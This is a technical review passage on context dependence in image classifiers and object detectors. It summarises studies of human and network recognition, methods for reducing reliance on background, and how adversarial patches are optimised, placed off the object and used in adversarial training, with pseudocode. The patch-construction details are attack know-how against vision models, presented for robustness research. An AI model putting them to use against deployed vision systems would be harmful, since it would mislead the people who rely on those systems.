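*Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) seems to contradict these results. It introduced a collection of unaltered photographs that object detectors get wrong, and found that a detector was insensitive to the background when naming objects.

The two findings may concern different kinds of context. Co-DINO is also a detector, and it lost only 2.9 points when the background changed, but 8.2 with four unusual neighbours. A test that changes the background could therefore show little effect even in a detector that depends noticeably on other objects. There is some older evidence of this kind of dependence. Xiao and colleagues report that Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos moved an object from one photograph into another and found that detectors labelled it differently depending on its position. The added object also caused errors on other objects in the picture.

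Detectors also differ from classifiers in that they must find objects as well as name them. The score that Gairola and colleagues used for Co-DINO falls if the detector misses an object or draws its box badly, even if it would have named the object correctly. Context could affect how well a detector finds objects more than how well it names them. Detectors also learn from images in which people have drawn a box around every object, which ties each name to the object's pixels instead of to the whole image.

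The choice of photographs may also matter. If a detector mislabels an object because of its shape or texture, changing the background will not correct the error, and a collection of photographs that detectors got wrong may contain many such objects. None of these studies tested the explanations against each other. A study could do so by giving a detector the correct bounding boxes, replacing the scenery and the neighbouring objects separately, and counting only labelling errors.

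## Deciding which context the classifier should keep

Context is worth using when an object is hard to identify on its own and its surroundings still predict its class where the classifier will be used. Small, blurred or half-hidden objects are the hardest to identify. For example, a pale smudge on a desk is probably a mouse if it is beside a keyboard. Surroundings remain predictive if objects keep appearing in their usual settings, as they might for a camera fixed above one production line. Someone therefore has to decide how much context dependence to remove before trying to reduce it.

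### When surroundings help people

Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, ran ten experiments on how surroundings affect recognition. They recruited 80 paid online workers per experiment and collected 64,000 trials. The 2,259 pictures came from COCO and showed 55 kinds of object. In most experiments, a box marked the object's location for one second, then the picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and the person typed one word for the object. An answer counted as correct if it matched one from a separate group who had seen the whole picture without a time limit.

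Context helped people recognize small objects much more than large ones. When people saw only the rectangle around the object, they correctly named 14% of the smallest objects (16 to 32 pixels across, in pictures of 1,024 by 1,280) and 67% of the largest (224 to 288 pixels). Showing the whole picture multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects and by 1.1 for the largest. That works out at roughly 66% and 74%, so the surroundings removed most of the difference in accuracy between small and large objects.

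A recognisable scene around the object helped people, but colour and texture alone were not enough. Lightly blurring the context made no detectable difference, and only heavy blurring removed the benefit. Cutting the picture into four pieces and shuffling them around the object did no harm either, although shuffling 16 or 64 pieces did. When the researchers replaced the surroundings with a texture that had the same low-level statistics, people did slightly worse than with no surroundings at all.

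The wrong scene also misled people. Zhang and colleagues pasted objects into other pictures at the same position. Surroundings from a picture of the same class helped people recognize small objects, though less than the original surroundings had. Surroundings from a different class made people less accurate than when they saw the object alone.

The researchers also built a network, CATNet, that receives an enlarged crop of the object and the whole picture. They trained it only on ordinary COCO photographs, and it showed much the same pattern as people did. The whole picture multiplied its accuracy by 2.5 for the smallest objects and 1.05 for the largest, and the wrong scene lowered its accuracy. CATNet chose from 55 labels while people could type any word, so comparing their patterns is more informative than comparing their accuracy.

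### People and networks in the wrong scene

If people also depend on context, a network that does so is not necessarily defective, though it may depend on context too much. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, tested VGG-16 on 40 objects, each pasted into a fitting scene and an unfitting one, such as a hatchet in a forest and in a supermarket. In the unfitting scenes, the network's top answer was correct 27 percentage points less often, and its top five answers included the correct label 20 points less often.

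The human figures come from two earlier studies that supplied the pictures. People's accuracy in naming the objects fell by 14 points in Davenport and Potter's 2004 study and by 13 in the 2013 study by Munneke and colleagues. Jacob and colleagues conclude that networks are more susceptible to context than people are.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. A drop of 27 points on 40 objects amounts to about 11 objects. If we treat the two sets of scenes as independent samples, its standard error is up to 11 points, nearly as large as the difference between the network and people. Jacob and colleagues also left out 16 of the original objects because ImageNet had no matching label. They note that the human results vary across people while the network's vary across scenes, which makes a significance test difficult.

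### Removing context dependence or making it conditional

The classifier can be trained to ignore context altogether, or to use it when the object is unclear and rely on it little otherwise.

Adding log-odds, as in the two-cue example, already gives context more influence when the object provides less evidence, so conditional use does not require a special mechanism. Suppose the context is right 70% of the time when the classifier is in use, which gives it log-odds of 0.85. It would outweigh a blurred object with log-odds of 0.41 but not a clear one with 4.60. However, ordinary training would weight the context by how well it predicted the label in the training images, instead of giving it 0.85.

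### Separate features for objects without their companions

Singh and colleagues tried to make context conditional for pairs of objects that usually appear together, such as skis and people. They first find the pairs that cause trouble. They train an ordinary classifier, which gives a separate probability for each kind of object, on 80% of the training images. On the other 20%, they calculate how much its probability for an object b depends on a possible companion z:

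$$\text{bias}(b,z) = \frac{\text{average probability of } b \text{ in images with } b \text{ and } z}{\text{average probability of } b \text{ in images with } b \text{ but not } z}$$

If the classifier gave skis an average probability of 0.8 with a person and 0.2 without one, the ratio would be 4. For each object, the researchers pick the companion with the highest ratio among those that appear with it at least 10 to 20% of the time, then keep the 20 most biased pairs. A high ratio suggests that the classifier uses the companion but doesn't prove it. Singh and colleagues observe that skateboards on their own appear from more varied viewpoints, which could also make them harder to recognise.

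Their first correction uses class activation maps, a kind of attribution map. During training, one penalty reduces the overlap between the map for skis and the map for the person. A second penalty keeps both maps close to those of an ordinary network, so they do not drift away from the objects altogether.

Their second correction splits the network's features. Just before the final scores, the network represents the picture as a list of numbers, x. The researchers divide this list at random into two halves, x_o and x_s, each with its own weights:

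$$\hat{y} = W_o^{\top}x_o + W_s^{\top}x_s$$

Most training images update both sets of weights. When skis appear without a person, the program replaces x_s with its recent average and blocks updates to W_s, so the image updates only W_o. Because such images are rare, the program multiplies the loss for each one by the square root of the ratio of images with the companion object to images without it. For skis in COCO-Stuff, the multiplier is √(2,209/29), or about 8.7. After training, the network always adds both halves and has no separate step for deciding whether to use the context.

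The table shows mean average precision for the 20 pairs in COCO-Stuff. This measure is higher when the network ranks pictures containing the object above pictures without it.

| Training method | Object without its companion | Object with its companion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5 | 66.2 |
| Activation maps kept apart | 26.4 | 64.9 |
| Features split | 28.8 | 66.0 |
| Ten times the weight on images without the companion | 30.4 | 60.8 |
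| No images of the object with its companion | 28.4 | 28.7 |

Splitting the features gained 4.3 points on objects without their companions and lost only 0.2 on objects with them. Giving the rare images extra weight gained more on the first group but lost 5.4 points on the second. Discarding the common images was far worse because it removed most pictures of the object. The two columns are not directly comparable, since average precision tends to be lower when fewer pictures contain the object.

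The gain was also uneven. Skis improved by 24.2 points and skateboards by 19.5, so these two account for about half of the average gain across 20 categories. On UnRel, a collection of photographs with unusual combinations of objects, the split raised the score from 42.0 to 52.1, but that test covered only three of the 20 categories. The method also needs labels for the companions, so it cannot correct for unlabelled cues.

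### Clear objects on random backgrounds, unclear objects on typical ones

Losing context should do the most harm when objects are degraded. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested deliberately degraded objects in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, which Singh and colleagues had not done. They pasted ten kinds of object onto ten plain colours in one dataset and ten kinds of scene in another. In most training images, each kind of object appeared against its own colour or scene. One test paired clear objects with random backgrounds. The other kept the usual pairings but degraded the objects with effects such as fog, blur and noise.

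Across 170 networks per dataset, those that did better on one test usually did worse on the other. The correlation was −0.938 for colours and −0.877 for scenes, where −1 is a perfect straight-line trade-off. But 110 of the 170 networks were trained with the researchers' own method, at 11 settings that shift the emphasis between object and background. Deliberately varying that emphasis probably strengthened the correlation.

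Among the other networks, a gain on one test did not always come with a loss on the other. On coloured backgrounds, all five established methods for ignoring misleading features did better than ordinary training on the test with random pairings and worse on the test with degraded objects. One of them, GroupDRO, gained 11.8 points on the first and lost 4.7 on the second. On scenes, however, GroupDRO did worse on both tests, while another method, MLDG, did slightly better on both.

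Ying and colleagues argue that doing well on both requires a network to represent objects and backgrounds separately and to give the background a small weight, enough to break ties. To encourage this, they trained on two extra kinds of image. In one, the object appeared on a random background and the network had to name the object. In the other, black pixels covered the object and the network had to name the background. The combined loss was

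$$L = L_{\text{task}} + 0.7\,L_{\text{object}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{background}}$$

On colours, accuracy with random pairings rose from 29.1% to 43.0%, but accuracy on degraded objects fell from 95.2% to 92.0%. On scenes, accuracy rose from 35.4% to 36.8% with random pairings and from 71.9% to 73.9% on degraded objects. With ten training runs per method, the 2.0-point gain is well beyond the variation between runs, but the 1.4-point gain is borderline. The researchers chose the weights 0.7 and 0.3 by looking at results on these two tests, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

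### Recognising the object first

Conditional use can also happen outside the network. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, classify the object on its own and then compare the answer with one based on the whole image. A detector first draws boxes around possible objects without naming them and gives each box a score, w, for how much it looks like an object. A classifier then labels each crop with some confidence, p. The program picks the crop for which w × p is largest. It uses that crop's label if

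$$w_{\text{crop}}\,p_{\text{crop}} > w_{\text{top}}\,p_{\text{image}}$$

where w_top is the highest box score in the image. Otherwise it uses the label for the whole image. If the chosen crop is also the top-scoring box, the scores cancel and the more confident answer wins.

The table shows the accuracy of ConvNeXt V2-Tiny, a modern convolutional network, with no further training. Hard ImageNet contains classes whose objects are strongly linked to their backgrounds, and ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because classifiers got them wrong.

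| Test images | Whole image | Object crop | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% |
| Animals on common backgrounds | 87.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% |

The combination kept most of cropping's benefit on unusual images and avoided its downside on Hard ImageNet. Some of that benefit comes from zooming in. Cutting the edges off every image, a standard practice in testing, raised accuracy on rare backgrounds to 76.7% without a detector. But this method reached only 13.8% on ImageNet-A, so finding the object matters there.

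Confidence does not always show whether context is trustworthy, because a network can be confident for the wrong reason. Spawrious, a synthetic dataset of dog breeds, pairs each breed with one kind of background in training and changes the pairings in the test. After training on this dataset, the network scored 37.9% on whole images, while a classifier trained on crops scored 94.3% on crops. Combining the two gave 83.0%, so adding context back lowered the score by about 11 points. The method also depends on finding the right object. Janouskova and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement on Hard ImageNet and with very large supervised networks to poor localisation.

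Another way to adjust for context while the classifier is in use is to alter its internal features. In *Context is All You Need*, Delanois, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compute the average features of pictures from the training context and of pictures from the new context. They then shift each new picture's features towards the first average and away from the second. In their example, VGG-19 labelled a picture of a cow on a beach "French bulldog". Shifting the picture's features towards farms and away from beaches changed the label to "ox". The method requires knowing both contexts in advance, so it would suit a camera moved to one new site better than a stream of pictures from many places.

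### The cost of removing useful background

The clearest measured loss comes from videos of human actions, where the setting often indicates the action. In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) trained networks on 50 kinds of action from Kinetics, a collection of such videos. They also tested the networks on videos that combine a person doing one action with the background of another. The table lists three results for each network, including how often it predicted the background's action in these combined videos.

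| Input and training | Ordinary videos correct | Swapped videos correct | Background's action named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole video | 49.9% | 9.6% | 23.4% |
| Person only | 23.5% | 23.3% | 2.1% |
| Both, added together inside the network | 52.2% | 12.8% | 20.4% |
| Both, with extra training on random backgrounds | 39.7% | 24.3% | 7.7% |

Removing the background more than halved accuracy on ordinary videos. Some of that loss may not be due to the missing scenery, since keeping only the person could also remove a racket or violin. Giving the network both inputs slightly improved accuracy on ordinary videos but left most of the background errors. Extra training on random backgrounds then removed many of those errors but lowered accuracy on ordinary videos by 12.4 points. That network was still more accurate than the person-only network on both ordinary and swapped-scene videos, so removing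 all the background was not the best way to handle swapped scenes.

### A procedure for deciding

The first step is to list the contexts the classifier will encounter in use, including scenery, neighbouring objects and camera positions, and to record which classes appear in each and how large and clear the objects are. If nearly every object is large and sharp, the results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that losing context will reduce accuracy only slightly, but the drop could be large if many objects are tiny.

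The next step is to estimate how reliable each context will be in use, ideally by labelling a sample of images from the intended setting instead of relying on the training set. Asking why a context and a class appear together also helps. Fungi grow in particular habitats, and Janouskova and colleagues found that adding a record of the habitat raised a crop-based classifier's accuracy on fungi from 44.0% to 48.2%. That link has a biological cause and is likely to persist, unlike a link between a plant disease and the table where the leaves were photographed.

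The next step is to price two kinds of error: mistakes caused by following misleading context, and mistakes caused by ignoring useful context. Let q be the share of images in use with misleading context. Suppose a correction gains G percentage points of accuracy on those images and loses H points on the rest, and that an error costs C_m on the first group and C_u on the second. The correction is worthwhile if

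$$H < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{C_m}{C_u}\cdot G$$

If all errors are equally serious, the figures from Zhou and colleagues imply that removing the background would be better only if more than about 66% of videos had mismatched backgrounds. The network with both inputs and extra training would be better than the ordinary network if more than about 41% did. That threshold falls to about 19% if errors on mismatched videos are three times as serious as other errors. These thresholds assume that the swapped videos resemble the mismatches that occur in use.

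If the unaltered test images mostly show the usual pairings, the same formula also sets an acceptable loss of *clean accuracy* (accuracy on those images). Suppose 10 of 200 sampled images have misleading context, errors on such images are ten times as serious, and the correction should raise accuracy on them by 15 points. The largest acceptable loss is then about 8 points. But with a sample of only 200, the true share of such images could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%, which puts the limit between roughly 5 and 15 points, so a larger sample may be worthwhile.

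It is best to set the limit on lost accuracy before training, because afterwards it is easy to justify whatever loss a favoured method causes. Small and blurred objects need a separate limit, because accuracy on them can fall sharply even when average accuracy falls only slightly.

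## Making adversarial patches that act from outside the object

For adversarial patch training to act only on the context, each patch must change the classifier's answer without covering any of the object. Researchers have made such patches since 2018 but disagree about why they work. The reason matters for training because a patch beside a cow may mislead a network quite differently from the way a beach behind the cow does.

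### The patch formula and the objective

A program builds a patched image with a binary mask m, which is 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

Here x is the photograph, p holds the patch's pixels, and ⊙ again multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term blanks out a region of the photograph, and the second fills it with the patch.

To choose the pixels, Brown and colleagues picked a target class ŷ, such as "toaster", and searched for the patch that gave this class the highest average log-probability:

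$$\max_{p}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P\left(\hat{y} \mid x'_i\right)$$

P is the probability the network gives to the target class. To make each patched image x'ᵢ, the program picks a photograph at random, transforms the patch (for example, by rotating or shrinking it), and pastes the patch at a random position. Because the average covers many photographs, transformations and positions, a patch that exploits the details of one photograph scores poorly. To cause any error rather than a chosen one, the program maximises the loss on the correct label.

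In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) used this method to make ten patches for testing classifiers. They started with a 50 by 50 square of random pixels, about 5% of a 224 by 224 image. In each of 5,000 rounds, their program rotated the patch by up to 22.5 degrees, shifted it by up to 68 pixels from the centre and pasted it onto 20 photographs. It then computed how each patch pixel affected the loss for the target class, added up the results from three networks, and adjusted the patch to lower that loss. The networks' parameters stayed fixed.

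Brown and colleagues tested their toaster patch at several sizes, pasting it at random positions on 400 photographs per size. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) reports that the patch, when made with full access to the network, had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time. A picture of a real toaster did much worse. The randomly placed patch sometimes covered the object, so these success rates include the effect of hiding it.

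### Keeping the patch off the object

The object mask, written here as o, gives a simple rule. A position is acceptable if the patch and the object share no pixels:

$$\sum m \odot o = 0$$

The program slides the patch's outline over the object mask, counts the object pixels inside the outline at each position, and keeps the positions where the count is zero. It has to count again after rotating the patch, because a rotated square is wider and taller than an upright one.

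Large objects leave little room for a patch outside them. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) placed a 100 by 100 pixel patch near the top left corner of 416 by 416 pixel images. They discarded photographs in which the patch would touch an object of the category under attack, which left 160 of 332 photographs of cats and 1,286 of 2,097 of people. Training under the same rule would use mostly photographs of small or off-centre objects, unless the patch shrinks to fit.

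Because receptive fields are wide, a patch can also affect the features at the object's position without touching the object. In *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured a radius of 71 pixels for the most influential part of a ResNet-50's receptive field, which is near the middle. Keeping patches that far from every object would rule out most positions in a 224-pixel image. It is more practical to record the distance between patch and object and check whether the effect fades with distance.

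### LaVAN's small patches in the corner

Karmon and colleagues set out to fool the classifier Inception v3 without covering the main object. Their patch was 42 by 42 pixels in a 299 by 299 image, about 2% of the area. They placed it near the corners, where it was least likely to cover the object. They optimized the patch to raise the score of the target class and lower the score of the class that currently scored highest.

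The researchers first optimised a separate patch for each combination of photograph, target class and position. In about 100 trials, 79% of the patches made the network at least 90% confident in the target class, 91% made that class its top answer, and 98% caused some error. But moving a patch by a single pixel made the network return to its original answer with high confidence.

They then optimised one patch for each of 14 target classes, using 100 photographs and random patch positions. The table shows the results on 100 new photographs, with the patch in the bottom right corner.

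| Network's answer | Unlimited pixel values | Valid pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| Target class, with at least 90% confidence | 43% | 28.3% |
| Target class, with any confidence | 89% | 74.1% |
| Any class other than the original | 100% | 78.9% |

The patches in the middle column contain values brighter or darker than any image file can store, so only the last column matters for training on images. In that column, in nearly all the errors, the classifier predicted the target class. Hiding 2% of the picture alone would not produce that pattern, so the patch's content must be responsible.

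### Choices when making patches for training

A defender needs a large number of patches that fool the network in its current state, whereas an attacker usually wants one patch that works anywhere.

Patches optimised for single images meet the first need, but they fail after a one-pixel shift, which suggests that a network could learn to resist them in an equally narrow way. A universal patch, which works on many images, is less fragile but harder to keep up to date. Metzen (2021) points out in *Meta Adversarial Training Against Universal Patches* that the best universal patch depends on the network's weights, which change during training.

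Training a patch to cause any error is easier than training it to produce a chosen class, and it directly raises the classifier's training loss. Choosing a class is useful when the defender knows which mistake the context causes, such as "sheep" on green hillsides, and it makes the results easier to interpret. When Pintor and colleagues tested their patches on MobileNet, a network they had not used to make the patches, accuracy fell from 73.7% to 54.1%, but the network predicted the target class only 1.7% of the time. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 62.5% to 49.5%, and the network predicted the target class 0.5% of the time. The patches were fairly near the centre of the image, so they probably caused many of these errors by covering part of the object.

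Larger patches are stronger, but they hide more of the context and have fewer positions where they miss the object. A square is the simplest shape. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), which attacks the image-and-text model CLIP, instead lets the optimiser choose the mask along with the pixels:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{adv}}\right] + \alpha\lVert m\rVert_1 + \beta\left(TV(m)+TV(p)\right)$$

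L_adv is the attack's loss, the α term penalises the mask's total area, and TV penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The mask could still spread onto the object, so a defender would have to multiply it by 1 − o at every step to keep it off. For training, varying the patch's size and shape at random is probably enough to stop the network from just learning to ignore squares.

### Where a patch does most damage

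A patch can be placed in a fixed position, a random position, or the position where it does the most harm. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) compared these options in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, using a benchmark called PatchMap. They pasted the ten ImageNet-Patch patches onto ImageNet's validation photographs at positions two pixels apart and recorded over 100 million predictions from a ResNet-50. The full design would require about 19 billion placements, and excluding those that extend beyond the frame does not explain the gap, so it is unclear how many photographs each result is based on.

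The table gives the share of photographs that the ResNet-50 classified correctly without a patch and incorrectly with one. For the "on the object" column, a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, found the position where the patch would cover the most object-like pixels. The last column counts a photograph if the patch caused an error in at least one position.

| Patch and width | Random position | Fixed position | On the object | Best position for each photograph |
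|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Plate", 50 pixels | 39% | 32% | 46% | 84% |
| "Plate", 25 pixels | 19% | 15% | 21% | 79% |
| "Electric guitar", 50 pixels | 32% | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| "Electric guitar", 25 pixels | 19% | 16% | 22% | 82% |

The patches did only 2 to 7 points more harm on the object than at random positions. Kimhi and colleagues did not repeat the test with noise patches, so some or all of this difference may come from hiding the object.

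The last column is far higher because it gives the worst case over thousands of positions, as *Noise or Signal* does for the most harmful backgrounds. Even a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, 0.2% of the image, worked in at least one position on 69% of photographs with "plate" and 71% with "electric guitar". Random placement during training would seldom hit these positions, but a defender can search for them with extra computation.

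Corners are convenient for keeping patches off the object, but patches may be weaker there. Karmon and colleagues also moved their universal patches across whole photographs. With unlimited pixel values, the target class reached 90% confidence at 83% of positions on average, compared with 43% of attempts in the bottom right corner. The corner is both outside the object and at the edge of the image, so this comparison doesn't show which of the two weakened the patch.

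### A detector that missed objects the patch did not touch

Saha and colleagues showed that a patch can be designed to affect an object detector's output for objects far from the patch, whereas Brown and colleagues had expected a toaster patch to have no effect on the rest of the picture. Saha and colleagues attacked YOLOv2, which divides the image into a grid and, for each cell, proposes boxes with a score for containing an object and a probability for each category. Their patch lowered the probability of one category, such as "train", in the cells where the trains were. They ignored false detections on the patch, so it could succeed only by making the detector miss real objects.

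The test used photographs of 20 categories from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection. Adversarial patches made separately for each photograph lowered mean average precision from 76.0 to 55.4. Using one patch per category, tested on new photographs, lowered it from 76.9 to 56.2. White squares, random noise and an out-of-context patch, placed in the same corner as the adversarial patches, left the score between 75.9 and 76.3, so a conspicuous square was not enough to cause the loss.

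Saha and colleagues attribute the effect to the detector's use of the surrounding scene and built a defence on that view. The results by category do not clearly support it. With one patch per category, aeroplanes lost 49.6 points and trains lost 45.5, which fits this explanation because both usually appear in distinctive surroundings. But dining tables do too, and they lost only 0.3 points, while cats, which appear almost anywhere, lost 36.2.

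### Imitation of scenery or an unusually strong signal

If a patch changes the network's prediction without touching the object, the network depends on context in a literal sense, because only the context changed. But training is meant to reduce dependence on natural context, such as grass and water, and a successful patch does not show that the network depends on those.

An adversarial patch may work by imitating scenery that the network associates with a class. For example, a network that uses sky as evidence for "aeroplane" has features that respond to sky, and optimisation could find pixels that activate those features more strongly than any real sky does. Such a patch would mislead the network through the same weights as misleading scenery, so training against it might make the network less vulnerable to both.

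Alternatively, the patch may produce an unusually strong signal for another class, which the network adds to its other evidence. A ResNet-50 scores the classes from features averaged over 49 positions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the object fills 12 positions and each contributes 5 to the score of the right class, 60 in total. If a patch affects only four positions, the wrong class scores higher when each of them contributes more than 15 to it. The patch doesn't change the evidence from the object, and it need not resemble any scene.

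Yu and colleagues found such unusually large signals in a ResNet-50 with patches covering 5% of the image. In the final layer, the patch changed the features at its centre by an average of 3.39 times the typical size of the features in the clean photograph. In an early layer, the ratio was only 1.05. Under simplifying assumptions, they calculated that a successful patch needs a final-layer ratio of at least about 2.2, and 99.2% of the images they tested exceeded it. *PatchGuard* (2020) makes a similar argument about networks with small receptive fields, where a patch reaches only a few features and so has to make them abnormally large.

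Karmon and colleagues disputed the related claim by Brown and colleagues that patches work because they are more salient than real objects. They adjusted patched images until the network's answer changed back, then located the square with the largest adjustments. It overlapped the patch in at most 5.4% of cases, and in under 1% for most versions of the test. A square placed at random would overlap a corner patch about 2.7% of the time, so the largest adjustments fell on the patch little or no more often than chance would predict. However, this method finds where small changes would alter the answer, and a different region may have produced that answer. If the patch's signal is very strong, small changes to the patch may barely weaken it, and strengthening the object's signal may be easier.

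Little in the patches' appearance suggests that they imitate scenery. In *PatchZero*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2023) describe patches as highly textured and unlike natural images. Karmon and colleagues saw fur, eyes and sometimes the target's overall shape in theirs, which suggests a miniature object rather than a scene. Their patch for "baseball" worked on nearly every kind of photograph, while the one for "volcano", the most scene-like of their targets, usually failed.

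YOLOv2 scores each cell of the image separately, so the patch must have affected the object's cell through that cell's wide receptive field, not through averaging over the whole image. Saha and colleagues confirmed this by shrinking the filters in the later layers to one by one. The patches then had no effect (the score was 59.55 before they were added and 59.57 after), although shrinking the filters had lowered the detector's score on clean photographs by 17 points. The experiment shows how the patch acts, but not that ordinary scenery has a comparable influence through the receptive field.

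In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) tried to make networks label cars and other moving objects in street scenes as background by altering only areas at least 100 pixels away from them. Their attack used norm-bounded perturbations rather than patches. It succeeded on 65% of the targeted pixels with PSANet, which connects every position to every other, and on 0% with FCN, which has the same ResNet backbone but no such connections. Those connections let a network use distant scenery, but they also let in distant interference of any kind, so the comparison doesn't show whether the attack worked by exploiting the network's use of context.

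For classifiers, the strong-signal explanation is better supported, mainly because Yu and colleagues measured the signal directly. A patch could still both produce a strong signal and exploit context, for instance by activating features for sky far beyond their normal range. The success rate of off-object patches is therefore a poor measure of how much a classifier relies on natural context.

### Controls that separate the two explanations

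A tester can compare optimised patches with other patches of the same size. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Test | If patches imitate scenery | If patches are strong signals |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise beside the object | Little effect | Little effect |
| Natural scenery typical of the target class, beside the object | More answers of the target class | Little effect |
| Optimised patch on the object instead of beside it, corrected for hiding the object | Weaker on the object | About equally strong |

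Noise patches show how many errors come from covering pixels or adding a strange square, though they cannot show which explanation is correct. The tester subtracts this number from the number of errors made with optimised patches at the same positions.

Natural patches should include both scenery and objects. Brown and colleagues' toaster picture tested whether a competing object was enough to change the classifier's answer, but they didn't test a piece of kitchen. A small piece of scenery contains less evidence than a whole background, so a weak effect proves little by itself. The tester should therefore also replace the full background in the same photographs. If the full replacement changes few answers and a small optimised patch changes many, the patch is supplying something that natural scenery does not.

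For the last comparison, the patches must be equally strong when no object is present. To check this, the tester can paste them onto plain grey images and keep those that give their target classes similar scores. The tester then places each patch on the object and beside it, at similar distances from the image's centre because patches may be weaker in the corners, and places a noise patch in the same positions.

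Karmon and colleagues came close to this comparison when they moved a "volcano" patch across a photograph of a gondola. The probability of "gondola" fell to nearly zero for patch positions across the image, which favours the strong-signal explanation. But the patch used pixel values outside the range an image can hold. They also had no noise patches as a control, so where the patch covered the boat, its effect can't be separated from the effect of hiding the boat.

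## Training a classifier on adversarial patches

The patches that fool a network change as it learns, so adversarial patch training requires new patches throughout. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) made a new patch for each image they altered and moved it to find positions where it was more effective.

### The training loop

Rao and colleagues used two collections of 32 by 32 pixel images. CIFAR-10 has photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and GTSRB has 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The researchers trained a 20-layer ResNet from scratch for 200 epochs (passes through the training images), in batches of 100 images. Half the images in each batch had no patch, and each of the others had an 8 by 8 pixel patch added, covering 6.25% of the image.

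```
for each batch of 100 images:
    set 50 images aside as clean
    for each other image x, with label y:
        p = random pixels
        m = 8x8 square at a starting position outside the centre
        repeat 25 times:
            x' = (1 - m) * x + m * p
            loss = L(network(x'), y)
            remember m and p if this loss is the highest so far
            p = p + step * sign(gradient of loss with respect to p)
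            clip p to valid pixel values
            for each direction in D:
                shift the patch 2 pixels and compute the new loss
            if the best shift beats loss and avoids the centre:
                move the patch there
        paste the remembered patch onto x
    update the network on all 100 images, with their true labels
```

D is the set of directions the search tries. The pixel updates are the projected gradient descent of ordinary adversarial training, confined to the patch. The network then trains on the most harmful version of the patch that the program found. The whole loop approximates this objective:

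$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{m,\,p} L\big(\theta,\,(1-m)\odot x + m\odot p,\,y\big)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

The first term is the loss with the worst patch, and the second keeps the network accurate on ordinary images.

The patch may not touch a 10 by 10 square in the centre of the image. Rao and colleagues found that without this rule, patches hid so much of the object that accuracy dropped significantly. But the square is only about a tenth of the image, and objects in CIFAR-10 usually fill much more than that, so many of these patches still cover part of the object. Training on them teaches the network to cope with partly hidden objects as well as with misleading signals beside the object.

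### Four ways to choose the position

The simplest placement option puts every patch in the same place, three pixels from the top and left edges. The second picks a random position for each image. The other two also start at a random position but then search for a better one. After each pixel update, one tries moving the patch in a single random direction, and the other tries all four directions and takes the best.

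Excluding the central square leaves 336 of the 625 possible positions. Trying each one would take 336 forward passes (a forward pass computes the network's answer). The four-direction search uses 100 forward passes to test positions over 25 steps, but it follows a single path and can get stuck at a position that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. It also compares each shifted patch's loss with the loss from before the latest pixel update. This saves a forward pass, but the patch may move when staying in place would have raised the loss more.

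### Results on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB

The table gives clean accuracy and *robust accuracy*, which is accuracy on test images altered by a stated attack. Here the attack uses the four-direction search and makes 33 attempts on each image, 30 with 100 steps and 3 with 1,000 steps. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly both without a patch and after every attempt.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | GTSRB, clean | GTSRB, robust |
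|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 1.2% |
| Squares of random pixels, random position | 90.9% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 20.1% |
| Adversarial patches, fixed position | 89.9% | 14.9% | 97.9% | 6.1% |
| Adversarial patches, random position | 90.9% | 36.7% | 97.9% | 83.6% |
| Adversarial patches, one-direction search | 91.3% | 37.2% | 97.6% | 89.6% |
| Adversarial patches, four-direction search | 91.2% | 54.9% | 97.3% | 89.4% |

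Training with squares of random pixels gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10, so adding arbitrary squares to the training images is not enough. The position of the training patches also mattered. On GTSRB, the network trained with patches in one place did worse than the one trained with random pixels, even though it was 97.0% accurate when the test patch was in that place.

Searching in four directions raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 18 points over random positions. With 1,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the choice of images can't explain the difference. But the table shows only one trained network per method, and another training run might give different figures.

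These attacks tailor a patch to each image, which makes them much stronger than a universal patch, where the same patch is used on every image. With universal patches for one target class, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 25.2% after normal training and 90.9% after training with the four-direction search.

### Whether clean accuracy falls

Adversarial training with norm-bounded perturbations usually lowers clean accuracy. Rao and colleagues claim that patch training does not, and the table supports them for these two datasets, but it does not show a clear improvement. On GTSRB, accuracy ranges from 97.3% to 98.0%, a difference of about nine of the 1,273 test images. On CIFAR-10, random squares account for 0.6 points of the 0.9-point gain from the four-direction search, so most of that gain may come simply from more varied training images.

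The researchers suggest that patched images differ so much from clean ones that learning to classify them does not interfere with classifying clean images. They did not test this. The equal mix of clean and patched images probably helps, but it cannot be the whole reason, because the same mix still lowers accuracy when norm-bounded perturbations replace the patches.

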